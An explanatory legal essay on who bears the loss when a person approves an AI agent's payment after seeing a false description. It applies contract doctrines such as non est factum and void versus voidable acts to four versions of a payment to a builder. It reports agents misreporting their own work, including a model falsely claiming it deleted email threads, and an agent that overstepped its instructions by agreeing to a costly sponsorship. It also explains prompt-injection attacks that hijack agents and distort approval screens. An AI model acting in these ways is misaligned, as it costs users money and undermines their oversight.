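# Who is responsible when a person approves an AI agent's action under deception

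## What is approved, and how the approval can be false

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as paying a bill, placing an order or changing a file. Before a consequential action, many agents show a person a short description of it and ask for approval. Sometimes the description is false, so the person approves one action, the agent takes another, and someone loses money. Who bears the loss depends on rules that courts and legislatures wrote mostly for paper signatures, bank transfers and defective goods. Those rules now have to cover software that writes its own approval requests.

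### From proposal to click

An agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text. Ordinary software turns some of that text into actions through functions called tools. To pay an invoice, the model reads the user's request and the invoice, then writes an instruction for a payment tool to send a certain amount to a certain account. The company that supplies the agent can have its software hold the instruction and show the user a description of it. Once she clicks to approve, the instruction goes to the bank, and the bank pays.

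The instruction that the bank will carry out can differ from the description that the person reads. Model Context Protocol, a technical standard for connecting models to tools, recommends, but does not require, that applications ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show her a tool's actual inputs before sending them. It does require applications to treat a tool's account of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted source. Commercial approval screens have their own formats. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a card that shows the app and the proposed action, with controls that may include denying it, allowing it once, allowing future low-risk actions too, or always allowing it.

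Clicking "allow once" approves one action, while clicking "always allow" gives standing permission for later actions that nobody has yet described to the user. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, for a browser agent, describes both options and a third between them: the agent proposes a plan, with the websites it will use and its approach, and one click approves the steps in that plan. For purchases, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* separates a "direct" mode, where the user sees the finished purchase and approves exactly that, from an "autonomous" mode, where she approves limits in advance and the agent later signs for a purchase that fits them.

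If a person approved a single payment and later disputes it, a court can compare the payment with the description she was given. If she gave a standing permission, there may be no description of that particular payment, and the dispute is about whether it fell within the limits she set. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Nobody had asked him to approve the sponsorship, whether with a true description or a false one. His complaint is that the agent went beyond its instructions, whereas a person who is given a false description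 and says yes has still approved something.

### The parties

The approver is the person who clicks, signs or otherwise consents. The vendor is the company that supplies the agent and designs its approval step. The relying party is the bank, merchant or other business that acts on the approval, believing it is sound. The deceiver is whoever causes the false description.

One company can fill two of these roles. For example, a bank that offers its own agent is both vendor and relying party. The agent is not on the list because it is not a legal person. It cannot own money or owe a debt, so somebody else bears any loss it causes.

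### Where a false description comes from

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text in material that an agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to the way language models work. Engineers learned to stop SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, including both the owner's orders and a stranger's email. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the weakness. He advises using ordinary code to restrict what the agent can do, and not using language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

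Vendors have offered the approval step as one defence against such attacks. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) stated that explicit confirmation before consequential actions reduces the harm they cause. This is no doubt true when the approval screen is accurate, but if the manipulated agent also writes the text on that screen, the safeguard depends on the agent it is meant to check.

A vendor can mislead users through wording, layout or default settings, with no outsider involved. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Most people would take "Needs approval" to mean that a person decides. Michael and Roesner found that an AI reviewer sometimes decided instead, without notifying the user; in one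 test it approved the creation of an email draft. Users could prevent this only by revoking the tool altogether. The label misled users about who was approving actions, and a payment screen could do the same. However, a draft email harms nobody, and Michael and Roesner could not inspect the internal workings of a closed product.

The counterparty, the person on the other side of the deal, may also lie, for example by sending an invoice for work not done or claiming a discount that never existed. The agent may pass on the lie word for word. Technical safeguards help little here. Under AP2, the merchant signs the details of the purchase, and the screen that collects the user's consent must run on conventional code with no language model in it. Those measures make it harder to switch the purchase between the consent screen and checkout, but they cannot ensure that the merchant's statements are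 true.

An agent may also misdescribe its own action when no human set out to deceive anyone. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of agents under pressure, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its query quota during an email clean-up, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. A different model made up identification numbers for a product return. Agents can also misreport their actions without pressure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that had no instruction or incentive to conceal anything. It also cites a count by Tang and colleagues in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes found in 20,574 coding sessions.

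Users notice this too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user reports of failures, classifies 679 of them, or 10.3%, as agents misstating what they had done. Another 213 concerned the state of the system the agent was working in. The typical error is overstating the success of the task, which accounted for 235 claims, or 69.3% of the total, in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). One agent assured the user that a program would start without hanging, based on a test that had not used the program's real services. The program hung as soon as the user tried it.

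These figures come from collections of failures, mostly in programming, so they don't measure how often payment screens are false. They mostly concern reports written after the work, not descriptions shown before the user approves an action. But a false report can affect a later approval. An agent that wrongly reports that a payment failed may well propose paying again, and the user will approve the second payment because they believe the first one failed.

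### One payment, four versions

A householder has used the same builder for years. Her AI agent has access to her email and can prepare payments from her bank account. It asks her to approve a payment of 10,000 to the builder, and she clicks to approve it.

| Version | What she reads | What happens | Source of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pay 10,000 to your builder | The money goes to an attacker's account | An outsider who manipulated the agent |
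| B | Pay 10,000 to your builder: last instalment, roof finished | The builder gets the money; the roof is not finished | The builder |
| C | Pay 10,000 to your builder | The money goes to a scaffolding firm whose invoice was in the same inbox | The agent's own error |
| D | Pay 10,000 to your builder, with the account details on a further screen | The money goes to an account she would have known was wrong | The vendor's design |

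A and C look the same to her, since she reads the same words, makes the same click and loses the same money. They differ only in whether someone deceived her, which she may not be able to find out. In B the money goes where she sent it, and the lie is about why she should send it. Lawyers call deception about the nature of an act "fraud in the factum" and deception about the reasons for it "fraud in the inducement". B looks like a plain case of fraud in the inducement. D can overlap with A or C, since something else must have put the wrong account number into the instruction. D differs because the true destination was available, but the vendor's layout kept it out of sight.

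In a variant of the example, the approver is a small firm acting through its bookkeeper. The bookkeeper is deceived, but the firm loses the money, and statutory consumer protections may not cover it. Someone other than the bookkeeper may also have decided whether approval is required. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* states that actions that change data need human approval by default, but that an agent's author can configure this.

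The firm's payment is the more realistic of the two at present. Bramwell (2026) reports in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* that the payments companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust have begun a live trial in which agents complete approved invoice payments on suppliers' websites. Consumer products are more restricted. Anthropic bars its browser agent from making purchases and financial transactions even if the user permits them, and OpenAI trained its 2025 agent to refuse bank transfers. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab said within one week in October that outside agents may not move customers' money. Schwab was blocking Meta's agent, Muse, dozens of times a week.

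The banks may change their position. PYMNTS also reports that Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers, and that 37% of heavy AI users already treat AI as their main tool for managing finances and banking. If the banks keep their current position, the householder's agent will probably come from her own bank, which would then find it harder to argue that it relied in good faith on someone else's screen.

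### Contract, fault and proof

A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. The householder has contracts with her builder, her bank and the vendor, and any of these contracts may settle in advance who pays when something goes wrong, whether or not anyone was careless. She has no contract with the attacker in version A or the scaffolding firm in version C, so she needs some other ground for a claim against them.

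One such ground is negligence, which means the defendant owed her reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused her loss. Another is strict liability, under which a defendant pays for certain kinds of harm even if it took every sensible precaution. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* calls the choice between them a core dispute about agents, and says responsibility can be divided among the maker of the model, the cloud provider, the company that deployed the agent, and the user. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that he does not expect American courts to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least where judges regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

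In Version C, if a strict rule applied and covered lost money as well as injury and damage, the householder would have to show that the agent paired the builder's name with the scaffolder's account number. In negligence, she would also have to show what the vendor ought to have done about such errors, and that doing it would have saved her 10,000.

Whoever carries the burden of proof must convince the court on a disputed point, and loses if the evidence is insufficient. That is a real danger for the householder, because the vendor may hold the records of what the agent read and displayed. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances alone, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. A payment to the wrong account shows that something failed, but it is less clear evidence of fault. It could result from an attack that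 no vendor could have stopped or from a mistake that a simple check would have caught.

Deciding who bears the loss of the 10,000 is separate from deciding who is to blame, meaning who acted wrongly. In version A the attacker is to blame but has usually disappeared with the money, so the loss falls on the householder, the bank or the vendor, none of whom lied. A bank may refund the householder under a refund rule even if it did nothing wrong, and she may get the refund even though she clicked without much thought. In version C it is hard to find anyone to blame. The scaffolding firm should generally return the money, but if it has since gone bankrupt, someone else has to bear the loss.

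## When deception cancels a signature

Suppose the householder wants her 10,000 back and argues that her approval never counted because the description she read was false. Courts have heard that argument about paper documents for more than four centuries. They start from a presumption against it, then ask whether somebody misled the signer, how far the document differed from what she thought she was signing, and whether she could have discovered the difference.

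### A signature binds, read or unread

In *L'Estrange v F Graucob Limited* (1934), the buyer had signed a company's order form with a clause excluding every warranty, express or implied. Scrutton LJ, in the English Court of Appeal, held that a person who signs contractual terms is bound by them, and that it is "wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not". American lawyers call this principle the duty to read, and Knapp (2015) discusses it as "a presumption of knowing assent". Scrutton LJ made an exception for fraud and for misrepresentation, meaning a false statement of fact that leads someone to make a contract.

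The rule is harsh on people who sign without reading, as most people do. But a lender who receives a signed mortgage cannot know whether the borrower read it. If not reading were an excuse, lenders could not rely on any signature, which would hurt honest borrowers too.

The court applied the exception in *Curtis v. Chemical Cleaning and Dyeing Co* (1951). Mrs Curtis took a white satin wedding dress to be cleaned, and the shop assistant asked her to sign a paper headed "Receipt". When she asked why, the assistant said, in effect, that the shop would not accept liability for certain risks, such as damage to the beads and sequins. The paper actually excluded liability for any damage, however it arose. The dress came back stained, and Mrs Curtis won £32 10s. Although the assistant had not meant to deceive her, the cleaners could not rely on a clause that their employee had misdescribed. Denning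 LJ added that any words or conduct are enough if they create a false impression of the clause, and that a literally true statement can mislead by leaving something out.

Much like that assistant, an approval card gives a short account of something longer, and the customer relies on that account when agreeing. If a vendor's screen misdescribes the vendor's own terms, *Curtis* suggests that the vendor cannot enforce the misdescribed part. The householder's case is harder because she wants to undo a payment made by a bank that may not have written any of the false description.

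### Void and voidable

A void act never had legal effect, so nobody can acquire rights through it. A voidable act is valid until the deceived party cancels it, and an innocent person who buys rights before then keeps them.

Oxford University Press' *Contract Law* reproduces two English cases in which this difference decided who bore the loss. In *Cundy v Lindsay* (1878), a fraudster called Blenkarn ordered handkerchiefs by post from their makers, signing his letters to look as if they came from Blenkiron & Co, a respectable firm in the same street. He never paid, and he sold 250 dozen of the handkerchiefs to Cundy, who suspected nothing. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the makers had never had a contract with Blenkarn, a man they had not heard of. Blenkarn therefore never owned the handkerchiefs and could not pass ownership to Cundy, who had to pay the makers for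 them.

In *Phillips v Brooks* (1919), a rogue told a jeweller in person that he was Sir George Bullough, wrote a bad cheque, and left with a ring worth £450. He pledged it for £350 to people who knew nothing of the fraud. Horridge J held that the jeweller had meant to sell to the man in front of him, whoever he was. The sale was therefore voidable, but the jeweller had not cancelled it before the ring was pledged, so he lost the case.

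Fraud in the factum makes an act void, and fraud in the inducement makes it voidable. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the distinction in *Langley v. FDIC* (1987). The Langleys had borrowed $450,000 to buy land in Louisiana and signed a promissory note. They alleged that the bank had told them the land covered 1,628.4 acres and included 400 mineral acres, when it covered only 1,522 and included only 75. The Court held that this could only be fraud in the inducement, since the Langleys knew they were signing a note. The note was therefore voidable rather than void, so the bank still had rights in it that passed to the federal deposit insurer when the bank failed. A banking statute then barred the Langleys from using the alleged misstatements as a defense against the insurer.

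In the householder's case, the bank is in the same position as Cundy and the pledgees of the ring. If her approval was void, the bank paid out her money without approval. If it was voidable, it was valid when the bank paid, and cancelling it later gives her a claim against the deceiver, who may have disappeared. Payment statutes now replace these rules for many transfers, but where no statute applies, who bears the loss of the 10,000 depends on whether her approval was void or voidable.

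### "It is not my deed"

The English defence that makes a signed document void is called *non est factum*, Latin for "it is not my deed". At first it protected people who had not signed at all. In *Thoroughgood's Case* (1584, but dated 1582 in some reports), the court extended it to an illiterate man who had signed a deed after someone misread it to him. The defence applied whether the person who misread the deed stood to gain or was a stranger.

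By the nineteenth century the defence covered ordinary written contracts and, in some circumstances, people who could read. In *Foster v Mackinnon* (1869) the signer had endorsed a bill of exchange, a tradable order to pay money, believing it was a guarantee. Byles J explained that such a signature has no force because "the mind of the signer did not accompany the signature". On that reasoning, the defence rests on the signer's lack of consent rather than on the fraud that usually causes it.

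Mason (2014), in *The Narrow Doctrine of Non Est Factum Under English Common Law*, gives *Lewis v Clay* (1897) as the classic successful use of this defence. A fraudster asked Clay to witness some deeds, said their contents were confidential, and covered the documents with a sheet of paper that had holes cut for the signatures. The documents were actually promissory notes, and Clay had signed as the person who would pay. The court released him. No case about a paper document is closer to an approval screen that shows a button and hides the instruction behind it, although Clay knew that he was not being shown everything.

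*Not My Doctrine* (Connell, 2016) describes the modern defence as one in which the signer relies on an "explainer" whose account of the document is fundamentally wrong. The explainer need not be the person who later enforces the document. For the householder, the explainer is the text on the approval card.

### Mrs Gallie's house

English courts take their current test from the House of Lords' decision in *Gallie v Lee* (1970), better known as *Saunders v Anglia Building Society*. Rose Gallie, a 78-year-old widow, wanted to give her leasehold house to her nephew on condition that she could go on living there, and she handed him the deeds. She knew that he meant to borrow money against the house and that his business associate, Lee, was helping him.

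In June 1962 Lee asked her to sign a document. She had broken her glasses and could not read it, so she asked what it was. Lee told her it was a deed of gift to her nephew. She signed, and the nephew signed as witness. The document in fact transferred the lease to Lee for £3,000, which he never paid and never meant to pay. Lee then mortgaged the house to a building society for £2,000, used the money to pay his debts, and defaulted on the instalments. The building society, which had lent in good faith, claimed the house.

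The trial judge believed Mrs Gallie. He found that she would never have considered a sale or gift to Lee, and he declared the document void. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, and the House of Lords upheld the reversal. By then Mrs Gallie had died, and her executor, Saunders, had taken her place in the case.

A signer who pleads *non est factum* has to prove both that the document was fundamentally different from what she believed it to be and that she was not careless in signing it, and Mrs Gallie failed to prove either.

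The Lords described the necessary difference in several ways. Lord Reid wanted it to be radical or fundamental, and would not accept a mistake only about a document's legal effect. Lord Wilberforce required a transaction "essentially different in substance or in kind from the transaction intended". Mrs Gallie had parted with her house as she meant to, and the only difference was the man who received it.

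In Mason's reading, she could have taken care simply by checking the name of the person she was conveying the house to. An earlier decision, *Carlisle and Cumberland Banking Company v Bragg* (1911), had let careless signers escape being bound by a document unless they owed a duty of care to the person who relied on it. The Lords rejected that decision, and English courts no longer follow it. A signer is now careless if she fails to take reasonable precautions to find out what the document is, and she has to prove that she took them.

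Courts judge those precautions by what someone in the signer's position could have done. Estates Gazette's *Haghighat v Bakhsh & others* summarises the case of an Iranian man who knew no English. He bought a flat and on the same day unknowingly signed it back to the seller, who mortgaged it to a bank. The court declared the transfer void and cancelled the bank's charge. Because the man could not read the papers, relying on the people present was careful enough. In the Irish case of *AIB v Higgins* (2015), a dyslexic borrower failed to show that he had not been negligent. According to A&L Goodbody's *Defendant failed to show that there was no negligence in signing loan*, he was an experienced businessman who knew that he was signing a loan document, and there was no evidence that he had even asked how much debt he was taking on.

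People who can read are much less likely to succeed with this defence. Lord Reid would allow it to them only in very exceptional circumstances, and thought that having trusted someone else was generally no excuse. Lord Wilberforce left some room for people tricked into signing a document with consequences totally different from those they intended. Even a careful signer may lose to an innocent third party. Mason cites *Norwich and Peterborough Building Society v Steed* (1993), where Scott LJ preferred the third party because the signer had made the fraud possible by signing.

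Côté (1972), in *Contracts-Mistake-Non Est Factum-Error as to Identity of Parties*, thought the Lords were wrong about carelessness. If a busy man posts a draft contract by mistake and discovers it within days, before anyone has acted on it, Côté could see no reason to hold him to it. In Côté's view, carelessness should count only where someone else has relied on the signature and would lose if it were cancelled. This is persuasive, but it does little for the householder, because it would protect her only until the bank relied on her click by making the transfer.

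### When the party enforcing the document did the misleading

Judges keep *non est factum* narrow partly to protect strangers who rely on signatures. That reason doesn't apply when the party enforcing the document misled the signer. In *Lloyds Bank PLC v Waterhouse* (1993), the bank sued on a guarantee, and the guarantor said the bank had misled him about what he was signing. His plea of *non est factum* failed, mainly because he had not taken proper care to protect himself. He still won because the bank could not enforce a guarantee it had obtained by misdescribing it. Woolf LJ thought the ordinary requirements of *non est factum* could put an unnecessarily heavy burden on the guarantor when no innocent third party was involved.

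A householder whose own bank supplied the agent should therefore claim misrepresentation first. That claim would not require her to show that the payment was fundamentally different from the one she had in mind. She would still have to show that the agent's description counts as the bank's statement, which is a question of agency law.

### The American test

American law makes the same distinction but words the test for a void act differently. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of case law, is not a statute, but courts often follow it. Section 163, most of which RVCC's *Real Assent* quotes, concerns misrepresentation about "the character or essential terms of a proposed contract". If it leads someone to behave as though she agreed, and she neither knows those terms nor has a reasonable opportunity to know them, she has not agreed. Under section 164(1),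 which covers ordinary deception, a contract is voidable if the other party's fraudulent or material misrepresentation induced a person to agree and she was justified in relying on it. "Material" means, roughly, important enough to sway a reasonable person. An important falsehood can therefore be enough even if it was told honestly, as in Mrs Curtis's case.

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states enact with variations, has a similar test for cheques and promissory notes. A holder in due course, meaning someone who takes a note for value, in good faith and without notice of problems, can disregard most of the signer's complaints, including fraud in the inducement. Section 3-305(a)(1)(iii), which the Massachusetts General Court enacted as part of *Section 3-305*, lists one complaint that the holder cannot disregard, which is fraud that led someone to sign without knowing,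 or having a "reasonable opportunity to learn", what kind of document it was or what its main terms were. The section does not govern bank transfers, so the householder could use it only by analogy, but it is still useful to her because courts applying it have had to say what a reasonable opportunity is.

One of them was the Supreme Court of New Mexico, in *Burchett v. Allied Concord Fin. Corp* (Carmody, 1964). A salesman called Kelly offered two couples aluminium siding for their houses, with a $100 credit for every further sale in the area. As they understood it, the siding would cost them nothing. Kelly gave them a printed contract to read and filled in other forms while they read it. They signed those forms without reading them, assuming that they matched the contract. The forms included promissory notes and mortgages on their homes, which a finance company bought.

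The trial judge cancelled the notes and mortgages, and the Supreme Court reversed him. Carmody adopted the test in the Code's official commentary, which depends on whether the signer's ignorance was excusable. The factors include her education and business experience, her ability to read English, her reasons for trusting the person who described the document, whether anyone else could have explained it, and whether she had to act without delay. Both couples could read English. They had met Kelly that day, had no reason to trust him, and did not have to hurry. The page they signed also carried a notice that nobody had authority to describe the work as a free job. Carmody sympathized with them but held that when one of two innocent people must suffer through a third person's act, the loss falls on the one who made the act possible.

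The American wording protects signers more than *Saunders* does in one respect. The commentary that Carmody quoted extends the defence to a person who knows she is signing a note but does not know its essential terms. Under English law, she would have to show that the whole transaction was of a different kind from the one she thought she was entering.

### The click as a signature

These cases all concern ink on paper. Section 2(8) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the model for most American states' law on electronic signatures, defines an electronic signature as an electronic sound, symbol or process that is "attached to or logically associated with a record" and that a person uses with the intent to sign that record. DLA Piper (2019) includes click-throughs in the definition. A click on "Approve" can therefore be a signature if the person means it as one. That intent is easier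 to show when the click approves a payment of 10,000 than when it answers the twentieth permission request of an afternoon.

The definition leaves open which record the householder signed. A paper signature is on the document that the lender later sees. On an approval screen, she sees the words "Pay 10,000 to your builder" and clicks to approve, while the bank receives a separate instruction containing an account number. If the record is the description, she never signed the instruction. That is the oldest form of *non est factum*, and Lord Reid thought the plea obviously applies to a person who did not sign the document at all. If the record is the instruction, she signed it unread, and *L'Estrange* counts against her.

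The householder has the stronger argument if the screen showed no part of the instruction, but the bank does if the screen showed the account number or made clear that her click would release an instruction the agent had prepared. Even if she wins on this point, the bank can argue that she had authorized the agent to send instructions, whether or not she signed this one.

She has a weaker case if she gave a standing permission. Mason cites *United Dominions Trust v Western* (1976), where the Court of Appeal saw no reason to treat a man who signs a blank form and trusts someone else to fill it in differently from one who signs a completed document without reading it. A user who clicks "always allow" similarly leaves the agent to fill in the amount and the recipient.

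### The 10,000: versions A and B

In version B, the builder lied about finishing the roof, but the householder knew that she was paying, how much, and to whom. The lie is therefore fraud in the inducement, which makes the payment voidable at most.

*First Department Explains Distinction Between Void and Voidable Documents and Corresponding Fraud* (Schlosser, 2017) quotes at length from a similar New York case, *Dalessio v Kressler* (2004). A man handed over a certified cheque. He said he did so because people had told him that his girlfriend needed $107,000 to clear a debt before she would marry him. He knew that he was signing a cheque, so any lie they told him was fraud in the inducement. The court also required a false statement of existing fact or, where the lie was a promise, proof that the person making it never intended to keep it. "Roof finished" is a statement of existing fact. If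 the builder had written "roof to be finished by Friday", the householder would have to prove that the builder never intended to finish it by then.

She can therefore pursue the builder, who told the lie and is easy to find. She has no claim against the bank, because it paid the person she named. If the builder has already used the money to pay an innocent supplier, the supplier keeps it.

Version A, in which the attacker gets the money, looks like the stronger case for cancellation, and perhaps it should be. Under *Saunders*, though, she has the same difficulty as Mrs Gallie, because she meant to send 10,000 from her account and did, although it went to someone else. New York law produced a similar result in *Weiss v Phillips* (2017), which Schlosser also discusses. An owner signed a blank deed believing that it would return a property to Phillips, and a paralegal used it to transfer the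 property to his mother and then to himself. The court held that the deed was voidable, so a lender who had since taken a mortgage from the wrongdoers was protected.

The householder can try to distinguish both cases. Mrs Gallie knew Lee, knew that he was helping to raise money on the house, and wanted the scheme to go ahead, whereas the householder knew nothing of the attacker. Paying her builder would have cleared a debt, but paying a thief gets her nothing and leaves the debt unpaid. She could also rely on Côté's criticism of *Saunders*, that Mrs Gallie's real mistake was about identity, as in *Cundy v Lindsay*, and that the law has long given relief for such mistakes. An English court would probably still hold that a payment to the wrong person is a payment. An American court applying section 163 could more easily find for her, because the recipient is surely an essential term of a payment,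 although *Weiss* shows that judges do not always agree.

In version C, the agent itself confuses the builder with the scaffolder, and there is no deceiver. She therefore cannot use the Code's defence, which requires fraud. Section 163 requires only a misrepresentation, and Byles J did not insist on fraud either, so she can still make those arguments on the same terms as in version A.

### Did she have a reasonable opportunity to learn the truth?

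The householder saw only the agent's summary. Even if the court accepts that the recipient was an essential term, she must still show that she had no reasonable opportunity to learn who the recipient was or, in England, that she took reasonable precautions.

The bank's best argument is that she did not have to rely on the summary. She could have opened her banking app, phoned the builder, or compared the account number with his last invoice. The commentary in *Burchett* expressly includes the possibility of getting independent information as a factor, and a builder she has used for years would have answered the phone. Nothing suggests that the bill could not wait an hour. She, not the bank, chose the agent and gave it access to her email. If either innocent party enabled the fraud, she did, by letting software read strangers' messages and then approving what it proposed. Lord Reid's remark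 about signers who relied on someone they trusted applies to her almost word for word.

The householder's best answer is that the careless signers in these cases had the true document in front of them. The couples in *Burchett* could have read the notes before signing, and Mrs Gallie would have seen Lee's name if she had been younger and wearing her glasses. The householder read everything she was given, and reading it again would not have helped. She is closer to the illiterate man in *Thoroughgood's Case*, who depended on someone else to read him the deed, or to the buyer in *Haghighat*, whom the court thought careful although he relied entirely on the people in the room. Carmody himself accepted that reasonable reliance on what someone says can excuse a failure to find out. The couples lost because Kelly was a stranger, whereas the householder's agent had paid her bills correctly for a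 year and the approval step was supposed to be the check on it.

The householder has the stronger argument on this point if she had no way to see the true instruction before she clicked and nothing looked odd. If she had to verify every payment by some other route, she would be doing the work she had given to the agent. Her argument weakens as the sum grows, because a phone call takes little effort when 10,000 is at risk, and it fails if the request contained a warning sign, such as a note that the builder had changed banks. A court deciding what was reasonable may not give much weight to how carefully people actually read approval screens.

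Better disclosure by the vendor can count against her. If the card displays the full payment instruction, as the Model Context Protocol recommends for a tool's inputs, the bank can argue that she had the chance to check the account number. Version D raises the same problem, because the account details were one screen away and she would have known that they were wrong. She can reply with Denning's point that a statement may be true and still mislead by what it leaves out, but that argument is strongest against the vendor who designed the screen. She has a better reply if she would not have recognised the number, because most people can learn very little from an account number about whose account it is. In *Saunders*, Viscount Dilhorne doubted that failing to read is always careless, and gave the example of an elderly woman who might read a document and be "none the wiser".

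## When a stranger did the deceiving: what the relying party had to notice

Most contract defences depend partly on what the other side did or knew, as Connell sets out in a table. A person who signed under duress must show that the party enforcing the contract applied the pressure, and a person who alone made a mistake must show that the other party knew of it. *Non est factum* is the exception, because courts usually examine only the signer. If the householder cannot meet its strict test, her case depends on what the business that relied on her approval should have noticed.

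Once the deceiver has vanished, a court may have to decide which of two honest parties should bear the loss, a duty Lord Cairns called "always a disagreeable one for any Court" in *Cundy v Lindsay*. In *Ingram v Little* (1961), two sisters agreed to sell their car for £717 to a man who called himself Hutchinson. They refused his cheque until one of them had gone to the post office and found a P. G. M. Hutchinson in the telephone directory at the address he had given. The cheque bounced, but by then a dealer had bought the car in good faith. The Court of Appeal held by a majority that the sisters had never had a contract with the rogue, so the dealer lost. Pearce LJ thought it unfortunate that a court cannot impose fairer terms once a contract is void, but added that the dealer had been no wiser or more careful than the sisters.

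### A lie told by an outsider

Under section 164(2) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a person deceived by someone who is not a party to the deal can cancel it unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the lie, and either gave value or relied substantially on the deal. Williston, in *Sec 1518 Misrepresentations By Third Persons*, gave the opposite default rule, that an outsider's lie was no ground for cancelling, and listed a few exceptions. One exception was a lie told by someone who was, or claimed to be, the agent of the party who benefited.

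Suppose the attacker in version A wants goods instead of cash. He orders roof tiles worth 10,000 from a builders' merchant and has the manipulated agent pay for them, while the householder reads "Pay 10,000 to your builder". He then drives the tiles away. The merchant has given up the tiles and never saw the approval card, so it can probably keep the money unless something about the order should have made it suspicious. If the householder phones while the tiles are still in the yard, the merchant has lost very little and has a much weaker reason to refuse a refund.

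In 1899, the New York Court of Appeals applied a similar rule to money. The victim of a third person's fraud cannot reclaim money from someone who received it in good faith, in the usual course of business and for valuable consideration. In that case, the third person had allegedly used the money to pay his own debt. On that reasoning, if the attacker already owed the merchant 10,000 and paid the debt with the householder's money, the merchant could keep the money without having supplied her with anything.

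### When an English bank is "put on inquiry"

English judges have said in more detail what should alert a relying party, mostly in cases about family homes. The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) summarizes the main cases, beginning with *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1994). Mrs O'Brien signed a second mortgage on the family home to secure the overdraft of a company in which her husband had an interest and she had none. He told her that the mortgage was limited to £60,000 and would last three weeks. She did not read it. The overdraft passed £154,000, and the bank tried to enforce the mortgage in full.

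The House of Lords let the bank recover only £60,000, the amount the husband had described to his wife. If courts treated approval screens the same way, a user who read "Pay 1,000" and approved what was really a payment of 10,000 would be liable for only 1,000.

The bank lost, though it had not lied, because it knew that a wife was guaranteeing her husband's debts. Such a deal does not appear to benefit her financially, and Lord Browne-Wilkinson saw a substantial risk that the husband had obtained her agreement by deceiving her or by undue influence (abusing his hold over her). A bank in that position is "put on inquiry", so the court treats it as knowing about the husband's wrongdoing unless it takes reasonable steps to satisfy itself that her agreement was properly obtained.

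*CIBC Mortgages v Pitt*, decided at the same time, had the opposite outcome. Mr Pitt had used undue influence to get his wife's agreement to a mortgage that paid for his share dealing, but the lender believed the couple were borrowing jointly to buy a second home. Nothing it saw suggested otherwise, so it could enforce the mortgage.

In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), which dealt with eight appeals, Lord Nicholls made the trigger simpler. A bank is put on inquiry whenever someone guarantees another person's debts and the relationship between them is not commercial. Despite the phrase, the bank does not have to investigate the marriage or find out whether anyone lied. It has to make sure that somebody explains the risk to the wife:

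- It writes to her directly, says that it needs written confirmation from a solicitor acting for her, and explains that she will not be able to dispute the deal afterwards.
- It asks her to choose the solicitor, who may also be her husband's.
- It supplies information about her husband's finances, and if he refuses to allow this, the deal cannot go ahead.
- It waits for her reply and for the solicitor's confirmation. If it suspects that someone has misled her, it must tell the solicitor why.

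These steps do not remove the risk of deception, but they normally protect the bank if she was deceived all the same.

Catherine Waller-Edwards owned a mortgage-free home worth about £600,000 and had £150,000 in savings. Under the influence of her partner, Nicholas Bishop, she exchanged them for a house he was building, and in 2013 the couple remortgaged it. The bank lent £384,000, knowing that £39,500 would pay off his car loan and credit card but not that another £142,000 would go to his former wife. Three courts held that the bank was not on inquiry. The trial judge thought that "just over 10%" of the borrowing was too little to make this a guarantee case.

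The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Court of Appeal. Lady Simler held that a lender is on inquiry whenever it can see that more than a trivial part of a couple's loan will pay the debts of only one of them. The Court of Appeal had questioned how a bank could know who benefited from the car or the credit card. Lady Simler thought this didn't matter, because the bank could see that Ms Waller-Edwards was taking on liability for debts that were not hers and getting nothing in return.

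The bank's counsel had argued that risk varies from loan to loan, so courts should look at each loan as a whole. Lady Simler replied that the protective steps do not vary, so a trigger that depended on the level of risk would serve no purpose. Staff can apply a fixed rule without judging each case, and she thought sending a letter would cost a bank less than arguing later about whether it should have sent one. Banks must still respond to "red flags", meaning signs of particular danger in a deal that otherwise looks ordinary.

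### Sharing the loss on a cheque

The Restatement and the English cases mostly address whether a deal stands. American cheque law can also divide the loss between two careless parties. It does not govern electronic payments, but judges have borrowed from it in disputes over them.

The impostor rule covers a firm that writes a cheque to a supplier because someone has impersonated the supplier or the supplier's representative. The impostor signs the back of the cheque in the supplier's name and deposits it. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 3-404*, that signature is effective in favour of a bank that pays in good faith, so the firm cannot get its money back by claiming forgery. According to the official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes with its own version of the section, the reason is that the firm was in the best position to avoid the fraud. Good faith requires both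 honesty and "the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing", according to the definition quoted in The Akron Legal News.

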